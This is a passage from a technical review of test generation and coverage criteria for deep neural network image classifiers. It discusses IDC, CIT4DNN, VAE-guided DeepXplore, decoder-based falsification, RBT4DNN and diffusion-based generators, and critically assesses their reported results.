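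### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Dola and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between IDC and the number of misclassified tests. They calculated these correlations by building 20 test sets for one latent dimension at a time. The first set contained every test image whose code fell in the first of the 20 intervals, and each later set added the images from the next interval, so the last set contained them all. They did this for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and later for ImageNet.

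Each set contains the one before it, so neither coverage nor the number of misclassified images can fall. The team used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values. Any two quantities that both keep rising will have a correlation close to 1, whatever the connection between them. For example, the number of images with an even file number would also correlate almost perfectly with faults. The result therefore cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effect of test set size. It does support the team's more modest observation that misclassified images appear throughout the latent space, not just in a few intervals.

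The team's comparison with mutation testing has a similar weakness. In mutation testing, a tester makes faulty versions of a network and counts how many the test set exposes. Splitting the MNIST test set into left-leaning and right-leaning digits lowered IDC from 59% to 36% and 33%, while the mutation score stayed at 100% for one part and fell to 93% for the other. Each part is less varied than the whole but also has fewer images.

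Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, tested IDC independently on image classifiers, using datasets that included ImageNet. They grouped misclassified images that looked alike and treated each group as one fault, so that failures with the same cause would count only once. For each network, they used samples of the training data to fit a curve that predicts, from a test set's IDC score, the share of faults the test set will find. They then checked the predictions on other test sets.

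Predicted and actual shares agreed closely in order and trend, with an R² of at least 0.90, but the typical error was 0.18. A test set predicted to find 60% of the faults could easily find 42% or 78%. The typical error was similar for distance-based surprise coverage (0.17) and lower for a mutation score (0.09). The curves differed between networks and were seldom straight, so Abbasishahkoo and colleagues warn against reading a raw IDC score as a measure of fault detection. Their samples also varied in size, which may account for part of the agreement between predicted and actual shares.

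A fairer test would compare sets of the same size. Byun's group came closer to this with an extended version of their own measure, although Dola and colleagues had written that nobody extended the original. They used seven latent dimensions, each divided into five or six intervals, and set the boundaries from the training data instead of assuming a Normal distribution. They went through a large pool of images in random order and kept each one that raised coverage, up to a limit. The table gives the share of chosen tests on which LeNet, the smallest of their three networks, failed.

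| Task | Random choice | Five intervals | Six intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 11.0% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 11.4% | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Steering a car from camera images | 16.0% | 34.5% | 46.7% |

Choosing test images to cover the latent space found fewer failures than choosing at random on digits, about as many on photographs, and far more on steering. The steering images came from different conditions than the training images, so a method that selects unfamiliar combinations had more to find. IDC might have discarded some of those images as out-of-distribution. On digits, picking the images the network was least certain about gave a failure rate of 41%.

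Coverage did help with balance, which is how closely the mix of correct answers in the chosen set matches the mix in the training data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, steering tests chosen for coverage scored about 0.8, against 0.64 for tests chosen at random. Balance matters to a tester who wants a fair estimate of a network's accuracy as well as examples of its failures. The experiment used full combinations and no OOD filter, so it did not test IDC itself, but it gives little reason to expect that higher latent coverage will reliably expose more failures in a test set of a given size.

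The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* presents both IDC and the Minnesota measure as black-box criteria, but recent experiments often leave them out. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared seven other criteria as guides for generating tests. The criteria differed little in how much retraining on the resulting tests improved the networks, but greatly in running time. The fastest, which measures how far tests spread from the centre of each class in the network's internal representation, finished in 128 minutes on average, while KMNC took more than two days.

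IDC would be slow in such a comparison unless the tester changed its OOD filter. That filter, likelihood regret, took 1.17 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on the Virginia team's hardware, so screening alone would take more than 32 hours for 100,000 candidate tests.

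## How can valid, varied and rare tests be generated?

A tester can get valid tests by generating many and discarding those that a VAE rejects, but if the generator ignores the input distribution, the VAE may reject nearly all of them. In one of their 2021 experiments, Dola and colleagues ran DeepXplore on LeNet-1 from 200 starting images. It produced 1,832 altered images on which the networks disagreed, and the VAE accepted one of them. The team therefore made the VAE part of the search.

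### Adding the VAE to DeepXplore

DeepXplore gives each image x a score J(x), which rises when the networks disagree and when more neurons activate. It works out how the score would respond to a change in each pixel (the gradient), then shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. The team's version raises a different quantity:

J(x) + λ · p(x)

Here p(x) is the VAE's reconstruction probability for the image and λ sets its weight. The researchers tried a range of values for λ and kept the best. After each step, the program checks whether the networks disagree and whether p(x) has reached the cut-off for a valid input. If both hold, it saves the image and moves on to the next starting image. Otherwise it continues for up to 30 steps.

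The new version found 5.6 times as many valid tests as DeepXplore on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Most of the MNIST gain came from three networks on which plain DeepXplore had found one to three valid tests. On the fourth, the number rose from 29 to 52.

Dola and colleagues report that their technique generates only valid tests. This is true by construction, because the same VAE guides the search and filters the results. On LeNet-1, the guided search produced 882 images on which the networks disagreed, but the VAE accepted only 29. Searching for images that the VAE scores highly may also lead to images that it wrongly accepts, such as the almost uniform ones that it accepted and people rejected in Riccio and Tonella's study. The team did not ask people to judge the new tests.

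The method also alters existing images, so the variety of its tests depends heavily on where it starts.

### Building a test set that covers the latent space

A VAE's decoder can produce an image from any latent point, so a tester can pick points that are spread out and needs no starting images. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, use this in a generator called CIT4DNN. Whereas IDC measures how many t-way combinations a test set contains, CIT4DNN builds a test set that contains all the feasible ones:

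1. The program builds a table with one column per latent dimension. Each row gives one interval for every dimension, and every feasible t-way combination appears in at least one row. The algorithm adapts one that Dwyer published with Myra Cohen and Jiangfan Shi in 2008 for software with many settings.
2. It draws a random latent point from the intervals in each row.
3. If the point lies outside the chosen shell, a constraint solver finds a point in the same intervals that lies inside it.
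4. The decoder turns each point into an image.

To get rare inputs, the tester gives two target densities, such as 0.9999 and 0.999999. CIT4DNN then takes points only from the region that the larger density includes and the smaller one excludes, which holds about one ten-thousandth of the probability. This region consists of two thin shells. Points in the outer shell have some unusually extreme features. Points in the inner shell, close to the origin, have nearly every feature close to its average, which is also unusual when there are many features.

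The table depends on the number of latent dimensions, not on the images, so testers can reuse it with any VAE that has the same number of dimensions. Swapping the table's columns gives another table that has the same coverage and almost always produces different tests.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a VAE has two latent dimensions, each with four intervals:

- A runs from −3.25 to −0.67.
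- B runs from −0.67 to 0.
- C runs from 0 to 0.67.
- D runs from 0.67 to 3.25.

The tester sets t = 1, so each interval has to appear at least once in each column, and asks for the region between densities 0.97 and 0.99. The outer part of that region is a ring between 2.898 and 3.255 units from the origin. (The example leaves out the inner ring.)

A row such as (B, B) is infeasible because every point with both coordinates between −0.67 and 0 lies within about 0.95 of the origin. The algorithm returns six rows: (A, A), (B, D), (C, A), (A, B), (D, C) and (D, D). Dola and colleagues write that six are required, but the middle four alone include every interval in both columns. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step regardless of the effect on later steps, so its table may not be the smallest possible.

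From the row (B, D), the program draws a point that falls short of the ring. The solver then looks for the squares of two new coordinates, a and b, that satisfy

0 < a ≤ 0.674²

0.674² ≤ b ≤ 3.255²

2.898² ≤ a + b ≤ 3.255²

Using squared coordinates makes the squared distance from the origin a simple sum, which is much easier for the solver to handle. The solver returns a = 0.04 and b = 9. Taking square roots and restoring the original signs gives the point (−0.2, 3), which is inside the ring at about 3.01 units from the origin. Swapping the columns changes the row to (D, B), which leads to a different point and image.

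### Do rare inputs reveal more faults?

The team tested CIT4DNN on five image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, TaxiNet and Udacity. The TaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's heading from pictures of a runway, and the Udacity networks steer a simulated car. For each dataset, the team compared ordinary tests, from the central 99% of the latent distribution, with rare tests, from the region between densities 0.9999 and 0.999999. They used 3-way combinations of 20 intervals and counted a fault whenever two networks trained for the same task disagreed.

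| Dataset | Ordinary tests | Faults | Rare tests | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14,658 | 768 (5.2%) | 16,073 | 3,145 (19.6%) |
| FashionMNIST | 17,777 | 4,341 (24.4%) | 18,366 | 4,953 (27.0%) |
| SVHN | 29,702 | 5,537 (18.6%) | 29,717 | 7,320 (24.6%) |
| TaxiNet | 13,504 | 1,739 (12.9%) | 15,446 | 2,626 (17.0%) |
| Udacity | 26,028 | 1,567 (6.0%) | 26,071 | 1,559 (6.0%) |

The rate of disagreement almost quadrupled on MNIST but did not rise on Udacity. Dola and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Udacity test set hardly grew. That explanation is weak, since the SVHN set hardly grew either and its faults rose by a third. The Udacity VAE may have been poor instead. The team found a generated image close to 27% of the real test images for Udacity, compared with at least 57% for every other dataset. The counts also combine the inner and outer shells, so they do not show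 whether extreme images or unusually average ones caused the extra disagreements.

To assess variety, the team compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a generator that varies features chosen by people, such as the brightness and slant of a digit. CIT4DNN's ordinary and rare tests together covered more combinations of these features, although it ran for under two minutes and DeepHyperion-CS ran for an hour. Variety also increased with t, but a larger t produces a much larger test set, which probably explains some of the increase.

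### Random sampling and Sinvad

A tester could also draw latent points at random and keep those that land in the right region. This works reasonably well for ordinary MNIST tests, where random sampling reached full 3-way coverage with 100,000 points in 137 seconds, while CIT4DNN needed 14,600 tests and 15 seconds. In the rare region, random sampling drew 1.5 billion points in an hour. Only 158,000 of them landed there, and they reached 88% coverage. CIT4DNN reached 100% in 74 seconds with about 16,000 tests.

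The gap in time is partly due to an inefficient baseline sampler. Under a Normal distribution, a point's direction from the origin is independent of its distance, so a better sampler could choose a random direction and then a distance within the shell, without wasting any draws. It would still need many more tests than CIT4DNN, because even the 158,000 points inside the region left 12% of the combinations uncovered. The reduction in tests is therefore more convincing than the reduction in time, particularly for a developer who will run the same test set many times.

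The team also compared CIT4DNN with Sinvad, which *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) describes as a VAE combined with targeted search. Sinvad looks for latent points that decode to inputs the network gets wrong. The researchers gave it five hours on a graphics processor for each of three datasets, while CIT4DNN took less than 15 minutes on an ordinary processor.

On ordinary inputs, CIT4DNN achieved about five times Sinvad's coverage and found more faults on two of the three datasets. The exception was MNIST, where Sinvad found 842 faults and CIT4DNN found 671. The team then drew a second sample by swapping the table's columns, which raised CIT4DNN's total to 1,339 after 50 seconds of generation. On rare inputs, CIT4DNN's fault count and coverage were both more than 50 times Sinvad's, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Sinvad does not target rare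 inputs.

### What a disagreement shows

CIT4DNN decodes images from points that may not correspond to any real digit, so some of the images could well be ambiguous. As with DeepXplore, two networks can disagree about an ambiguous image without either being wrong.

The team's figures suggest this concern is real. Their two MNIST networks misclassify 0.95% and 1.47% of the standard test images, so they can disagree on at most 2.42% of them. They disagreed on 5.2% of CIT4DNN's ordinary tests. On FashionMNIST, the highest possible disagreement rate for real test images is about 14%, and the rate for ordinary generated tests was 24%. On SVHN, the figures are 8% and 19%. Either the generated images are harder than real ones or many have no clear answer. The same doubt applies more strongly to the rare tests.

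The researchers compared CIT4DNN's images statistically with real test images, looked at samples, and concluded that its tests are as realistic as any its VAE can generate. But they made the statistical comparison only for ordinary tests. They expect that going too far into the tails will produce inputs that do not resemble the training data, and they leave finding that limit to later work. One could check the rare tests directly by showing people a sample of the 3,145 rare MNIST images on which the networks disagreed and asking which digit each one shows.

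For steering and heading angles, the team counted a fault when the two networks' outputs had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range. A test therefore passes when one network steers gently left and the other sharply left, even on a straight road.

### Checking stated properties on realistic inputs

A stated property can replace the second network as the test oracle. For example, the property might require that whenever a clothing classifier's top answer is "sneaker", it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". A verifier tries to prove that the property holds for every input, and a falsifier searches for an input that violates it. Both normally allow any arrangement of pixels as input, so the violations they find often look like random noise.

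In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), Toledo, Shriver, Dwyer and a fourth author placed a VAE's decoder in front of the network to prevent this. The tools analyse N(M(z)), where M is the decoder and N is the network, and search over latent points z with each coordinate between −c and c. Any violation they find therefore comes from an image that the decoder can produce.

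The researchers tried four falsifiers and three verifiers on 20 properties of a clothing classifier, running each tool five times. To measure realism, they passed each violating image through a larger VAE and scored how closely the output matched the image, with 1 meaning a perfect copy. The median score rose from under 0.1 without the decoder to over 0.6 with it. The number of violations fell, from 85 to 71 for the most successful falsifier. One verifier completed 25 proofs with the decoder, counting repeated runs, whereas no verifier had proved any of the properties for unrestricted pixels.

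Those proofs cover very little, though, because the researchers used a decoder with two latent dimensions and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons to keep the problem small enough for the verifiers. A property that holds for every image this decoder can generate may still fail on a real photograph of a shoe.

They also tested DroNet, a network that steers a small drone, on ten properties that forbid sharp turns when the estimated risk of collision is low. A falsifier found violations of all ten without a model of the data, of six with a VAE, and of two with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The number of properties that DroNet is found to violate on "realistic" inputs thus depends on the model of the data, much as the number of invalid tests did in the team's other 2021 paper.

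The limits on z are also looser than CIT4DNN's shell. In 512 dimensions, which the drone's models used, nearly all of a standard Normal distribution lies about 23 units from the origin. If each coordinate can range from −3 to 3, the corners of the permitted region are 68 units from the origin, so a falsifier may still search far from typical images.

### Generating tests from written requirements

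The properties in that study restrict a network's outputs, but many real requirements also specify when the restriction applies. For instance, a car should not accelerate if another vehicle is close ahead in the same lane. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), including Dola and Dwyer, generate tests from such requirements. The "if" part (the precondition) determines what the image must show, and the "then" part (the postcondition) serves as the test oracle.

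The method first labels the training images with terms from the requirements, such as "within 10 metres" or "in the same lane". It selects the images that meet a precondition and uses them to adapt Flux, a large text-to-image model. Flux is a diffusion model, which means it has learned to turn random noise into an image through many small corrections. The adapted model takes the precondition as a prompt and produces new images of that situation. The tester runs the network under test on these images and checks whether its output meets the postcondition.

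This gives the tester another way to generate rare inputs. On MNIST, the researchers chose combinations found in fewer than 1% of the images, such as a very thick 7. CIT4DNN finds rare inputs by their position in the latent space, while this method lets a person describe in words what is rare about them.

Across 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving, 91.9% of the generated images met their precondition, according to classifiers trained to check for each term. The tests produced failures for 17 of the requirements. For ten cases with many failures, several of the authors looked at 30 failing images each and estimated that false alarms were below 11.5%.

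That figure, however, is a share of all tests, not of the failures a developer would have to examine. One requirement was that the car should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. Its false-alarm rate was 11.3%, yet all 30 failures the researchers examined were false alarms, because each image showed a vehicle within 10 metres and the network was right not to accelerate. When the researchers adapted Flux again, leaving out training images of cars 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one test in 1,000 failed, and it was also a false alarm.

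Other failures pointed to a flaw in the requirement. The driving network often failed to slow down for a red light, but in the failing images the researchers examined, the light was far away. They suggest that a developer might add a distance limit to the requirement.

RBT4DNN does not yet measure how thoroughly its tests cover the situations a precondition describes. Mozumder and colleagues propose adapting CIT4DNN's systematic coverage for this, so that a test set without failures would still count as evidence.

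### Diffusion models as test generators

Other researchers have also moved beyond VAEs, which struggle with complex images, according to *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026). In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models using the same search procedure. The search starts from a latent point whose image the classifier labels correctly, then mutates and recombines points until the label changes. The comparison covered five tasks and used 364 human assessors. VAEs and GANs did well on MNIST and SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more tests that were valid and still showed the intended object. These results support the team's choice of a VAE for digits, but not for detailed photographs.

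In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) control a diffusion model more precisely with a method called HyNeA. HyNeA generates an image from noise and attaches a small trainable network to the diffusion model, which stays fixed. It then adjusts the added network until the classifier makes a chosen mistake, while a penalty keeps the image close to the original.

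On ten ImageNet classes, every HyNeA test changed the classifier's answer. Human raters still saw the original object in 79% of their judgements, compared with 46% for GIFTbench, which applies a genetic search to a diffusion model, and 29% for Mimicry, which uses a GAN. So even with the best of the three, about a fifth of the judgements did not confirm that the classifier had made a mistake. Only 20 people gave usable answers, their agreement was only fair, and GIFTbench's score is based on four images.

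HyNeA took between 64 and 98 seconds per ImageNet test on average. It looks for a failure near one image and doesn't measure how much of the distribution the tests cover. Adding CIT4DNN's coverage guarantee would be difficult. The MNIST VAE has nine latent dimensions, which give 672,000 three-way combinations of 20 intervals. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a common diffusion model, starts a 512-by-512-pixel image from 16,384 random numbers, which would give about 6 × 10^15 combinations. There is also little reason to expect any one of those numbers to control a feature such as size or slant.
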